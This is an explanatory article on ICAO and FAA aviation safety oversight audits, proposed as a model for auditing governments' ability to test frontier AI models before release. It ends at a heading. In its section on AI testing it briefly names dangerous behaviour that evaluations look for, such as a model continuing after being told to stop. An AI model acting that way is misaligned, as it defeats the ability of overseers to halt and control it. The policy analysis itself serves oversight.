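# Aviation safety oversight audits as a model for auditing states' capacity to test frontier AI

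## Why aviation audits governments, and why the idea is raised for AI

Aviation safety oversight audits examine governments. Auditors visit a country's aviation regulator and check whether it has the laws, inspectors and procedures to keep the country's airlines safe. They do not judge individual airlines or aeroplanes. Two organisations run the main programmes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, audits how its member states oversee safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to, and restricts the airlines of countries that fail.

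A similar audit for artificial intelligence would examine the governments that test powerful AI models, so that other governments know whose test results they can rely on. No such audit appears to exist. Whether one could work depends a good deal on why aviation needed audits of governments when airlines already had inspectors.

### The rule that makes states depend on each other

In 1944 representatives of 52 countries met in Chicago and signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which settled who checks aircraft that fly abroad. Every aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state issues or validates the crew's licences and the certificate of airworthiness, which declares the aircraft fit to fly. Article 33 requires other states to recognise these documents as valid if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the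 minimum standards" set under the Convention (treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, 1953).

The same treaty founded ICAO and gave it the job of adopting those standards, on subjects from pilot licensing to accident investigation. A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO's Council then tells the other states. ICAO also adopts recommended practices, which states can depart from without notifying it, as a 1948 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand explains.

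Recognition spares each country from having to certify every foreign aircraft and pilot itself. But it also means that someone who boards a foreign airliner in New York relies on inspectors whom the US government neither hires nor supervises. The proviso in Article 33 offers limited protection because its wording concerns the requirements under which a state issued a certificate, and a country can copy ICAO's standards into its law without employing anyone to enforce them. The receiving state also cannot find out much at the airport. Article 16 lets it search a foreign aircraft and inspect its documents, but the home regulator issued the most important ones.

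That regulator is the civil aviation authority, the national body that licenses and inspects a state's airlines, pilots, aircraft and airports. Safety oversight means what a state does, mostly through this authority, to make sure the people and organizations it regulates follow its safety rules.

Oversight includes inspecting and certifying airlines, while auditing the regulator is a separate task. An inspector who walks round a parked aircraft may spot a worn tyre. An official who certifies an airline, before it may carry passengers, checks whether its maintenance programme would catch worn tyres in general. An auditor of the regulator checks whether it employs anyone qualified to judge a maintenance programme, when that person last visited the airline, and what happened to the findings. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* treats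 certification and surveillance as duties of the state and lists them among the eight "critical elements" of oversight that ICAO's auditors examine.

The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) drew the same contrast between programmes that assess airlines and the FAA's programme, which evaluates their regulators. The FAA states in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* that an assessment does not evaluate the safety compliance of any particular carrier. Conversely, European authorities inspect foreign aircraft on the tarmac in a common format, but treat the results as on-the-spot assessments that do not replace proper oversight in the home country.

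### From trust to audits

Until 1991, when a foreign airline applied to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation accepted the licence from the airline's home government as evidence that it could operate safely. According to *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (the audit agency of Congress, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), the department in effect assumed that every country that had signed the Chicago Convention complied with its standards. By then 173 countries had signed.

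The crash of Avianca flight 052 on 25 January 1990 drew attention to that assumption. The Colombian Boeing 707 was flying from Bogotá to New York when it ran out of fuel, after controllers had held it in bad weather for about an hour and 17 minutes. It crashed in Cove Neck, on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The accident is an odd origin for a programme that audits regulators. In *Avianca, The Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the crew's poor fuel management and their failure to tell controllers that they had an emergency. It listed the FAA's management of traffic among the contributing factors. The board addressed recommendations to the Colombian authority but did not name its oversight as a cause.

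In December 1990 Newsday, Long Island's newspaper, ran a five-part series on the poor safety of some foreign airlines. *Foreign Airlines Using U.S. Airports*, a 1995 article by Newsday journalists in the Los Angeles Times, put the chance of dying on a flight between 1985 and 1994 at about one in 1.1 million on foreign airlines and one in 8.1 million on American ones. The figures are Newsday's own and exclude several carriers, including Aeroflot, for lack of traffic data. Congress pressed the FAA to act.

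Sending more inspectors out to foreign aircraft was far from a practical response, as the GAO's figures show. About 300 foreign airlines from 94 countries held US licences in 1992, and those with large aircraft alone made some 900 flights a day to and from American cities. About 2 per cent of the FAA's roughly 2,500 field inspectors, or around 50 people, worked on foreign carriers. Their routine checks covered aircraft markings, certificates and crew licences. Even after an inspector saw corrosion under both wings of a foreign aircraft and rivet heads missing from its skin in the spring of 1992, the aircraft kept flying into the United States for two more weeks, because inspectors were unsure how far the corrosion went. The FAA did not examine the carrier's other aircraft.

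FAA officials regarded thorough inspection of an airline as its home government's job, and they worried that other governments would retaliate against American carriers if the FAA did it. The GAO thought this too cautious. It read the Convention as not requiring countries to accept certificates from a country that fails the standards, and concluded that the FAA could and should inspect such a country's airlines in depth.

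From August 1991, the FAA visited the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines had applied to fly to the United States. GAO reported that nine of the first fifteen did not meet international standards. The deficiencies included having no operations or airworthiness inspectors, no aviation regulations, or no technical expertise to certify and oversee an airline. An inspector checking an aircraft on arrival in the United States could not have seen these problems. The FAA made the programme formal on 24 August 1992, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016). It rates a country Category 1 if the regulator meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1994) reports that the FAA had assessed 30 authorities by October 1994 and that the Department of Transportation had published the results.

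Colombia passed the FAA's audit of its safety oversight. Newsday's reporters complained in the Los Angeles Times that the FAA had passed countries that had safety regulations but bad safety records. The complaint is fair given what people expect from such an audit, but the FAA had set out to measure compliance with international oversight standards, not crashes.

ICAO moved more slowly and began with volunteers. In 1992 its Assembly, in which all member states sit, noted the concern that some of them might have difficulty carrying out their oversight duties. Voluntary assessments started in 1996. Graham Warwick, reporting from Montreal for FlightGlobal, counted some 85 states that had asked for an assessment and about 70 assessments completed. The explanations for poor oversight were that governments were badly informed, short of money or without the necessary legislation. But a state that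 expected to do badly did not have to ask for an assessment. The heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal in November 1997 to plan a strategy, and the following year the Assembly endorsed regular, mandatory audits and agreed funding for them. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in January 1999, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. At first it covered only personnel licensing, the operation of aircraft and airworthiness, and the first round of audits and follow-up visits took until 2004.

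### Where AI testing could create the same dependence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. One model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and run long tasks on a computer, so nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with it. A pre-deployment evaluation tests such a model before its developer releases it. The evaluations relevant to this comparison test for dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, or dangerous behaviour, such as continuing after being told to stop. A testing body is a public institution that runs these evaluations. Several governments have set one up, usually called an AI safety or security institute.

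Governments have a reason to do some frontier AI testing themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies do more of the auditing where information is sensitive, checking a company's claims is expensive, risks are uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. Aviation is one of their cases of heavy public involvement. They judge that advanced AI has a similar profile and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models. They acknowledge that their evidence is descriptive, since they looked at who audits each industry and did not measure how well the audits work. They also considered only audits within a single jurisdiction, which leaves open what should happen when a model is tested in one country but people in another are exposed to it.

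Suppose a group of states agreed to keep any frontier model out of their markets until a public testing body had evaluated it. A developer then presents a clean result from its home state's testing body. The other members can accept the result, repeat the tests or refuse the model, roughly the choice the United States had with foreign airlines. Accepting is easiest. But if every member accepts every other member's results, the group is only as safe as its weakest testing body, and a developer with a doubtful model has a strong incentive to go there first.

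The parallel is weaker in one respect. A foreign airline's maintenance base may be on another continent, whereas a tester can query a model from anywhere. A doubtful government could therefore run its own black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tests, in which the tester also examines the model's internal workings, and the grey-box tests in between require access that a developer may not want to give to a dozen governments. They also require skilled people whom most governments do not employ. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing, though they call their capacity figures rough approximations. A small state would probably have to rely on others for the deeper tests.

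Relying on others' evaluations also has larger consequences for software than for aircraft. Aircraft of the same type age differently and get different maintenance, but copies of one version of a model are nearly identical. A single evaluation could therefore serve every country where people use that version, or mislead them all if it is bad.

### What a credible test result needs

Other governments can rely on a test result only if competent, independent testers produced it, other testers can reproduce it, and somebody acts on it.

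Competence comes first because incompetence is hard to see from outside. A team that lacks the skill to draw out what a model can do will report that it found no dangerous capability, and its report will look just like one on a harmless model. Similarly, a country with no aviation inspectors finds no violations. Stein and colleagues add that even expert testers need access to the model and enough staff and money to use that access.

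An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays it. Private auditors did poor work when they shared conflicts of interest with the firms they audited, according to research cited in the same paper. A public body avoids that problem, but its government may badly want the national AI company to succeed. Even the strongest aviation regulators can face such doubts. After the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, foreign authorities came to trust FAA certification less, according to industry stakeholders interviewed by the GAO and quoted in AIN's *GAO* (2024). Approving an aircraft design is a different task from overseeing airlines, but the foreign authorities were in a similar position because they had relied on another state's judgement and could not easily redo the assessment themselves.

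A result is repeatable if a second capable team, with the same version of the model and the same access, would reach much the same answer. This requires written methods and records. A finding protects people only if someone has the power to delay or restrict the model and is willing to use it. Stein and colleagues want regulators to tie test results to enforcement and developers to commit in advance to how they will respond to bad results.

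Testing capacity means the legal powers, access, staff, equipment, methods and follow-up a state needs to test frontier AI. Auditing that capacity would be a form of jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a state regulates adequately rather than certifying each of its companies.

The biggest difficulty in applying the aviation model to AI concerns standards. ICAO's auditors use standard questions derived from the Chicago Convention, the standards in its technical annexes and ICAO's guidance material, so when they record a failure they can point to a text that governments had adopted before the audit. There were 18 of these annexes by 1992. The FAA's programme began 48 years after the Chicago conference, and ICAO's mandatory audits began 55 years after it. By then, governments had spent half a century working out what adequate oversight of an airline consists of.

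When the FAA's assessors found in the early 1990s that pilots were going without annual proficiency checks, they could judge the regulator against an international standard and did not have to define pilot competence themselves. AI testing has few agreed standards of that sort. An auditor could still check whether a testing body has legal powers, qualified staff and access to models before release. It would be much harder to audit whether the body's test for help with biological weapons is a good one, and competent experts might disagree about it. Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to carry out audits partly to develop a science of evaluations, which is sensible because the field does not have one yet.

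## How ICAO audits a state and calculates its score

ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions about a state's laws, staff, records and inspections. Each question tests one of the eight critical elements of an oversight system in one field of aviation. ICAO sets out these elements, numbered CE-1 to CE-8, in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention. The state's score is the share of satisfactory answers.

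### The eight critical elements

CE-1 to CE-5 cover what a state must set up before its inspectors can do useful work. CE-1 is primary aviation legislation, the law that gives the state its powers over aviation. It must give inspectors legal access to the aircraft, facilities, staff and records of the companies they oversee.

CE-2, specific operating regulations, covers the detailed rules that put ICAO's standards into national law. One such rule concerns the runway end safety area, a clear strip beyond the runway for aircraft that overrun it or touch down short. In the report on its 2022 to 2024 audits, ICAO found that 57 per cent of states had not yet regulated these strips or made sure airports provide them.

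Under CE-3, state system and functions, ICAO checks whether the state has an authority with clear duties and enough staff and money. About 45 per cent of states do not make sure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays better. CE-3 also requires the state to give its oversight staff guidance on conflicts of interest.

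CE-4, qualified technical personnel, covers the qualifications and training of those staff. Only 40 per cent of states have a properly working training programme for their airworthiness inspectors. CE-5 covers technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information. For example, an inspector who visits an air traffic control centre needs a checklist of what to verify and how. ICAO found that states often write guidance for air navigation inspectors that mirrors the audit questions, and that such guidance usually doesn't make clear what the inspector should check or how. These states seem to have written the guidance to prepare for the audit rather than to help their inspectors.

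CE-6 to CE-8 cover what the state then does with its laws and staff. CE-6 (licensing, certification, authorisation and approval) covers the checks required before anyone may fly passengers, repair aircraft or run an airport. Nearly 30 per cent of states lack detailed procedures to ensure that an airline complies with all the regulations before certifying it. CE-7 (surveillance) covers the checks that come afterwards. About 45 per cent of states have not finished setting up a full programme for monitoring the airlines they have certified.

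CE-8 is the resolution of safety issues. If an inspector finds that an airline has skipped maintenance checks, and the airline promises to improve but has changed nothing six months later, the state should be able to fine it, restrict its operations or suspend its certificate. About 40 per cent of states have no working procedure for such graduated penalties. States are much better at passing aviation laws than at getting problems fixed. At the end of 2024, their average score was 78.3 per cent for CE-1 (legislation) and 57.1 per cent for CE-8.

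### Eight audit areas, and one place for each question

ICAO also divides its questions by subject into eight audit areas: legislation and regulations, the organisation of civil aviation, personnel licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident and incident investigation, air navigation services (which include air traffic control, charts, weather information, and search and rescue), and aerodromes and ground aids. ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes to its audits in 2005.

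Legislation is both an element and an area. The legislation area covers aviation law in general, while licensing, operations and the other technical areas each include questions about the rules in their own field.

Each protocol question belongs to exactly one element and one area. The questions below paraphrase shortcomings that ICAO reports. Their assignment to elements and areas is illustrative and follows ICAO's definitions.

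| Question | Critical element | Audit area |
|---|---|---|
| Do the regulations specify which occurrences people must report, and how soon? | CE-2 | Accident and incident investigation |
| Does the state train its airworthiness inspectors under a complete programme? | CE-4 | Airworthiness |
| Does the state check an airline's ground-handling procedures before certifying it? | CE-6 | Aircraft operations |
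| Does the state inspect certified airports under a formal programme? | CE-7 | Aerodromes and ground aids |
| Does the state act when an air navigation provider leaves a deficiency uncorrected? | CE-8 | Air navigation services |

Because ICAO sorts audit questions by both oversight task and area of aviation, it can calculate a score for surveillance across all areas, or for everything to do with airports. A state that licenses pilots well but neglects its airports will score lower on airports than on pilot licensing.

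Besides the Convention and its annexes, ICAO draws the questions from its procedures for air navigation and from guidance material. A group of experts who reviewed the programme in connection with a 2018 conference objected to questions that rested only on recommended practices or guidance, which states are not obliged to follow. They did not want ICAO to use the audit to impose requirements that its members had never adopted as standards. ICAO's meeting paper *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2024) contains their recommendations. The initials in the title stand for the audit programme and its current form, the continuous monitoring approach.

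The experts counted about 1,000 questions and advised ICAO to cut the number by 10 to 20 per cent. ICAO deleted 178 questions from its 2017 edition. The 2020 edition, which applied to audits from January 2022, had 790. In its report on 2022 to 2024, ICAO still lists failure to apply guidance material among the grounds for a finding.

At the end of 2024 ICAO published a further edition, which it planned to use for activities starting after 1 July 2025. This edition adds a ninth audit area, the state safety programme, which is a government's overall system for managing aviation risks. ICAO previously assessed these programmes separately and graded them by maturity. In the new edition auditors mark them satisfactory or not satisfactory, as they do everything else, though they are supposed to look at how a programme performs as well as whether it exists. ICAO planned trials for 2025 and would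 set the starting date for the safety-management questions based on the results.

### Turning answers into a score

An auditor can mark a question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The effective implementation score is

satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

Suppose that 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state, perhaps because nobody there designs or builds aircraft. Of the remaining 750, the auditors mark 515 satisfactory and 235 not satisfactory. The score is 515 ÷ 750, or 68.7 per cent, which matches the average ICAO reports for its member states at the end of 2024. If the state then corrects the problems behind 60 of these findings and ICAO verifies the corrections, the score rises to 575 ÷ 750, or 76.7 per cent.

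Each answer in this example is worth 0.13 of a percentage point, whatever its subject, so a missing manual lowers the score as much as a missing surveillance programme. The score can also rise without the state correcting anything. If ICAO accepted that 50 of the unsatisfactory questions did not apply to the state, the score would rise to 515 ÷ 700, or 73.6 per cent.

In recommendations that ICAO circulated, the experts who reviewed the programme recognised the problem with giving every question equal weight. They pointed out that questions about documentation usually bear less directly on the risk in flight than others, and that an average can conceal a serious gap. ICAO also asked about some subjects repeatedly. The old list contained 13 questions on how states grant exemptions from their rules and eight on how they notify ICAO of differences from its standards. A state with no proper system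 for exemptions could lose up to 13 marks for what was largely one failing.

ICAO kept the equal weights in the overall score and added two narrower scores, one of which uses only priority questions. The experts' criteria for choosing these questions included a direct link to significant safety concerns, ICAO's most serious findings, and a danger that safety problems would go unnoticed or unresolved if the state did badly on them. The experts wanted priority questions to make up 20 to 25 per cent of the total and to apply to most states.

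To see what the priority score adds, suppose that 180 of the 750 applicable questions are priority questions. Two states each have 515 satisfactory answers and score 68.7 per cent overall. One has satisfied 90 of the priority questions and the other 150, so their priority scores are 50 and 83.3 per cent. If the state with the lower priority score closes 60 findings, all on ordinary paperwork, its overall score rises to 76.7 per cent but its priority score stays at 50. A minister who sees only the overall score will think the country is catching up. ICAO advises states with a low priority score to deal with the weaknesses urgently.

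The other narrow score, called the implementation score, covers CE-6 to CE-8. The experts argued that these elements correlate more closely with safety in operation because they show whether a state carries out its written procedures. A state can buy a set of regulations fairly quickly, but it needs years to build up a record of inspections.

Comparisons with older results need some care. According to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011), the overall figure then measured the lack of effective implementation. It was an average of eight figures, one for each critical element, so an element with 30 questions would have counted as much as one with 200. ICAO now pools all the questions. It also recalculates every state's score when it changes the list of questions, so a score can move a little without any change in the country.

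### From selection to closure

ICAO considers risk when choosing which states to audit each year. It looks at a state's previous results, the amount of aviation there and its progress on earlier findings. It publishes a provisional plan in June and an updated one in January. A state can also ask for a visit. The experts also wanted ICAO to consider political stability and upheavals inside the authority. An advisory group later recommended that ICAO define its indicators more fully, including their sources and relative weights, which suggests that choosing states had involved a fair amount of judgement.

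ICAO completed 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024. At that rate of 12 a year, it would need about 16 years to fully audit all 193 member states. This limited capacity is one reason ICAO launched its continuous monitoring approach in 2013. Between audits, ICAO collects information through an online system and updates a state's score whenever the status of a question changes.

Before the auditors arrive, a national coordinator compiles information reported by the state, including a questionnaire on its aviation activity, a checklist comparing national rules with ICAO's standards, and a self-assessment against the protocol questions. ICAO does not validate this material but uses it to prepare for the audit and decide its scope. A state cannot raise its score by marking itself satisfactory on every question.

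The visit usually lasts about two weeks. ICAO's auditors were in the United States from 10 to 24 July 2024 and in China from 16 to 30 April 2024, so large aviation powers go through the same procedure as other states. The auditors look for objective evidence, which ICAO defined in its manual as verifiable information that a documented system exists and produces the results it should. For a question about airline surveillance, an auditor would want to see the inspection schedule, some completed reports and a record of what the airlines did in response, as well as the inspection manual.

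The state must prove that it complies. When ICAO cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, it issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". Inspectors who did the work but kept poor records will therefore look much the same to an auditor as inspectors who didn't do it. Accepting a state's assurances instead would bring back the reliance on trust that audits were meant to replace.

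The state responds to its findings with a corrective action plan, which should remove the cause of each problem and not just the symptom. ICAO reviews the plan, then the state carries it out and uploads evidence. One finding can contain several deficiencies, and ICAO closes it only after verifying the evidence that the state has resolved all of them. ICAO gives no partial credit, so a state that fixes four out of five deficiencies still has the question marked not satisfactory.

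ICAO can check some corrections from its headquarters in Montreal. This off-site validation mainly suits questions about legislation, regulations, policies and written procedures, which ICAO can largely answer by reading the documents. For questions that need an on-site check, ICAO sends a validation mission, whose members collect and assess evidence in the country before headquarters validates it.

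The interval before a validation mission varies widely. Armenia's audit ended in February 2024 and its mission came that August, whereas Albania was audited in July 2022 and had its mission in December 2024. Zimbabwe had an off-site validation in September 2022 and a mission in June 2023. The experts thought a follow-up audit might be more appropriate than a validation mission if ICAO had last examined the state more than six years earlier or the authority had since been reorganised.

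### Information requests and significant safety concerns

If a problem cannot wait for the next audit, ICAO can send the state a mandatory information request, a formal demand for an explanation or evidence. ICAO's report lists completed off-site work on such requests for Russia in 2022, Egypt in 2023 and Rwanda in 2024. ICAO describes this work as managing or validating protocol questions, so a state's reply can apparently change its answers, and hence its score, without a visit.

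A significant safety concern is more serious than an ordinary finding. ICAO raises one when a state lets the holder of an approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements in national rules and ICAO's standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. An ordinary finding might be that the authority lacks a complete procedure for certifying airlines. A significant safety concern might arise if airlines it had certified were flying abroad without meeting the minimum requirements.

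The process can begin during an audit or another ICAO activity, when the team tells the state about a potential significant safety concern. The state can then act before ICAO confirms the concern. In some cases, according to the expert review that ICAO circulated, a state eliminated the immediate risk, for example by revoking the approvals of the affected companies, so ICAO did not issue a significant safety concern.

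Grounding a badly supervised airline quickly protects its passengers, but it doesn't make the state authority that approved the airline any more competent, and that authority may approve another like it. The experts recommended that such states receive help and closer monitoring. They also wanted ICAO to treat an episode like this as a reason to visit the state again.

If the risk remains and ICAO confirms the concern, all member states can see it in the online system. To have the concern lifted, the state must take immediate action that resolves it (a "mitigating measure") and send evidence. ICAO can assess the evidence off-site, as it did with Eritrea in September 2022, or during a validation mission.

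ICAO's *USOAP Results*, which presents the audit scores, cautions that a significant safety concern does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or air navigation provider has a safety deficiency. This does not quite fit the definition, which refers to approval holders that fall below the minimum. The caution makes more sense given that ICAO audits states rather than individual airlines or providers. An airline may be well run even though its regulator approved it without a proper check, but other governments have no good reason to assume that it is.

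A state can have a high score and a significant safety concern at the same time, because the concern is separate from the percentage and may involve only a handful of questions. In the worked example above, five questions would change the score by less than one point.

### Nigeria, from 70 to 91 per cent

ICAO audited Nigeria from 30 August to 11 September 2023 and gave it a score of 70.12 per cent. The Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority (NCAA) later described this as below the global safety standard, although it was slightly above the 68.67 per cent average ICAO reported for the end of 2024. Nigeria analysed the causes of the audit findings and wrote corrective action plans, which ICAO accepted.

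The work that followed covered most of the critical elements. Chris Najomo, the head of the authority, listed it in an opening speech reported in *Aviation Safety Oversight* (Sumaina, 2026). More than 100 flight operations and airworthiness inspectors had taken courses in Italy and Dubai, and some were training on the job under an agreement with Rwanda's authority. Nigeria had bought software for licensing and for safety reports, tightened its procedure for turning ICAO standards into national rules, and put its international airports through a five-stage certification process.

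A team from ICAO's regional office also visited Nigeria in February 2026 to help with preparations, according to NCAA's *Nigeria Steps Up Aviation Safety as ICAO WACAF ROST Arrives* (2026). Experts from BAGASOO, a regional safety oversight organisation in West Africa, supported the authority before and during the validation mission. One part of ICAO thus helped a state prepare two months before another part examined it. This is defensible because the aim is to get the deficiencies fixed, but it means the examination assessed Nigeria at its best prepared.

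The mission ran from 15 to 22 April 2026. It covered all eight audit areas and included visits to a regional office of the authority and to aviation companies, according to NCAA's *Nigeria Commences ICAO Coordinated Validation Mission to Improve Aviation Safety Oversight Capabilities* (2026). The score at the closing briefing was 91.45 per cent. It was provisional because ICAO's audit section still had to validate the results, according to NCAA's *Nigeria Records 91.4% in Aviation Safety Rating as ICAO Concludes ICVM Audit* (2026).

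By November 2026 Nigerian officials were citing a score of 91.30 per cent. If about 750 questions apply to Nigeria, this differs from the April figure by a single answer. On the same assumption, Nigeria had turned about 160 answers from not satisfactory to satisfactory since 2023, which left about 65 not satisfactory. The biggest known gain was in aerodromes and ground aids, where the score rose from roughly 57.6 to 95.16 per cent, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *NCAA fortifies aerodrome certification oversight, trains inspectors* (2026). Five international airports now hold certificates.

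Such a leap is less surprising given what a validation mission does. NCAA's *Najomo Advocates Inter-Agency Cooperation to Scale ICVM Hurdle* (2026) explained before the visit that the purpose was to review deficiencies ICAO had already identified, check corrective actions and update the score. The team spends its time on unsatisfactory answers that the state says it has put right, and these can improve or stay as they were. Answers that were satisfactory in 2023 mostly keep their marks, even if the inspector who earned one of them has since left for an airline.

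A full audit rechecks a state's earlier answers and often lowers its score. Of the 46 audits that ICAO carried out between 2013 and 2017, 27 lowered the state's score and 17 raised it, according to the expert review that ICAO circulated. The experts proposed visits of one or two days to recheck a few questions that a state had previously passed. Nigeria's score of 91.30 per cent is good evidence that it fixed most of the problems auditors found in 2023, but weaker evidence about the rest of its oversight system. The next full audit will be a better test of that.

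Nigeria may also be an example of a high score and a significant safety concern occurring together. Omobola (2026), in *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA*, reports that the aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, praised the country's airspace agency for the timely closure of a concern that ICAO's team had raised. Omobola does not say what the concern was or make clear whether the team raised it during the mission or afterwards. The minister now wants a score of at least 99 per cent and has asked the agency and the regulator to deal with the remaining questions on air navigation.

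### Who audits, and who puts it off

ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024. It has too few staff of its own to run the programme, so most of the work depends on experts whom governments lend for short periods to audit other states. Longer secondments have come from Canada, China, the Dominican Republic, France, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United States and the European Union's aviation safety agency. Standard questions limit how much an auditor's own preferences can affect the result, and ICAO checks auditors' performance through team leaders' reports and a technical review.

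Each auditor specialises. Of the 114 on the roster, 29 were qualified to audit air navigation services but only 14 to audit accident investigation, the area where states score worst. The auditors' age is also a concern. According to ICAO, two were under 40 and 34 were 60 or older. Candidates take an online course and an instructor-led preparation course, then work on a real audit under supervision. They must be fluent in English, French or Spanish and have at least a working knowledge of English. The budget member states agreed in 2022 covered only part of what the programme needed, so ICAO's secretary general had to find additional money.

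ICAO reports that audited states were satisfied in 94 per cent of the feedback they gave. This is weak evidence that the audits are accurate, since a state has little reason to complain about a generous result.

Between 1999 and the end of 2024, ICAO audited 187 of its 193 member states. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. ICAO audited Afghanistan and Iraq through documents alone, a method it uses where security conditions rule out a visit or there is very little aviation. A documentary audit does not produce a score.

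Nearly every government has let the auditors in, but not always on the planned date. States postponed ten activities in 2022 to 2024, which ICAO calls a significant increase. Some may have had good reasons, but a cancelled visit still wastes the time of borrowed experts and deprives trainees of an audit they needed to qualify. It also means that a state ICAO had chosen as a priority isn't examined until a later plan.

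ICAO's Assembly has urged states to accept planned activities without changes unless they have compelling reasons. An advisory group proposed firmer measures. It wanted states to give at least 120 days' notice of a postponement, and ICAO would invite a state that gave less notice, without exceptional circumstances, to repay the costs ICAO could not recover. ICAO reports that it addressed these measures in the 2023 edition of its audit manual. It also records postponements and the reasons for them in its activity plan.

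ICAO's strongest measure against a postponement is to issue a mandatory information request, which it may follow with a significant safety concern if appropriate. Postponing an audit could therefore lead to the finding the state wanted to avoid. This threat is probably less useful than it sounds, because a delayed visit does not show that any airline falls below minimum requirements. ICAO would presumably need evidence from the information request, or a refusal to answer it, to justify a concern.

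### What the public can see

The voluntary assessments of the 1990s were largely confidential. ICAO gave the full report to the assessed state and a summary to the others, according to its 2011 manual. It later published results with the consent of governments. FlightGlobal's *ICAO publishes safety 'white-list' of aviation states* reported that more than 140 of the then 190 member states had agreed to publication.

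Today anyone can look up a state's score from its latest ICAO activity on a public website, see it broken down by audit area, and compare it with other states or the world average. ICAO also publishes a report every three years with average results by region and a list of its visits. The public can see that a country scored badly on airports, for example, but not which airport questions it failed.

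Member states can see much more through the online system, including one another's audit reports, the findings on individual questions, significant safety concerns, and a dashboard with the priority and implementation scores. A regulator deciding how far to trust a foreign authority can therefore examine specific findings as well as the average score. Under a code of conduct that ICAO's Council endorsed in 2011, the information ICAO generates is to be used only to improve aviation safety.

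A state's self-assessment and similar submissions are visible only to that state and ICAO, which needs the state's permission to release them. This confidentiality gives officials some reason to be candid about weaknesses before an audit.

Only member states can see the activity plan. The public can look up a government's score, but cannot use the plan to check whether that government has postponed the audit that would update it.

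## How the FAA turns a rating into limits on foreign airlines

ICAO reports a state's failings to other governments, but it has no power to stop an airline from flying. Each government decides what to do. The United States bases its decision on its own rating, which it can enforce because foreign airlines need its permission to fly to the country.

### The permit behind the rating

Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled airline may fly into another country only with that country's permission. A foreign airline that wants to serve the United States applies to the Department of Transportation for a permit. To use its own aircraft, it also needs operations specifications, which are the FAA's conditions for its flights. Before the department issues the permit, it asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator can certify and supervise international airlines. If the answer is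 no, even a well-run airline cannot start flying its own aircraft to the United States.

The same test applies to code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another airline's flight under its own flight number. An American airline can start selling a foreign partner's flights this way only if the partner's regulator passes, even if the flights don't go to or from the United States.

Under the model agreement that the United States uses for air services, either government can also ask for consultations about the other's safety standards, and can restrict the other's airlines if that government does not correct a problem within a reasonable time. On paper, Mexico could therefore question the FAA's supervision of American airlines, as the FAA questions Mexico's supervision of its own.

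In May 2024 Congress wrote the assessments into Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The FAA must regularly assess foreign oversight against the minimum standards in ICAO's annexes on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. If a country does not correct a failing, the FAA may withhold, revoke or attach conditions to its airlines' authority to operate. The FAA must also publish the country's name and brief two congressional committees. If it sees a threat to passengers, it can act at once, without completing the full procedure.

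### From application to rating

An airline's application starts the process for a country without a rating. The FAA assessed Kazakhstan from 21 to 25 September 2026 because Air Astana had applied for permission to fly to the United States, according to Lifenews.kz's *Эксперты FAA завершили работу по оценке безопасности полетов в Казахстане* (2026). The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2022) that it waits for such an application because many earlier requests came from countries with no airline ready to make the flight.

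In the same notice, the FAA said it repeats a risk analysis of Category 1 countries at least once a year. It considers unresolved ICAO findings, complaints from other regulators, inspections of parked aircraft and the time since it last assessed the country. A country in Category 2 can ask for a reassessment when it thinks it is ready.

Before its visit, which usually takes a week, the FAA asks the regulator to fill in a checklist. The checklist groups its questions under ICAO's eight critical elements but leaves out airports, air traffic management and aviation security. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the team has a leader and at least one expert each in operations, maintenance and aviation law. The team works through the checklist with local officials and examines a sample of records.

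The team usually visits an airline too, as it did with Air Astana on the fourth day in Kazakhstan. The FAA uses these visits to see how the regulator deals with the airline. For instance, if an inspector's file records that he told the airline to revise a manual, the airline can show whether he came back to check.

The FAA's experts gave an oral briefing on their last day in Kazakhstan. Lifenews.kz reports that they praised the country's progress and political will. The FAA still had to send a formal notice and hold final discussions with the Kazakh authorities before deciding on a rating.

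Under the 2024 law, the FAA must start these final discussions within 90 days of notifying a country that it has found a failing. The two sides review each finding, and the FAA marks it open or closed in a record that both sign. A regulator can therefore do badly during the visit and still get Category 1 if it corrects the problems in time. If it doesn't, the FAA assigns Category 2 and announces the rating.

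Under its 2013 policy, the FAA can use reliable information from another source, such as ICAO, instead of visiting the country. This avoids duplicate work, but a country might reasonably object to losing market access because of an inspection that the FAA did not carry out.

### What Category 2 stops

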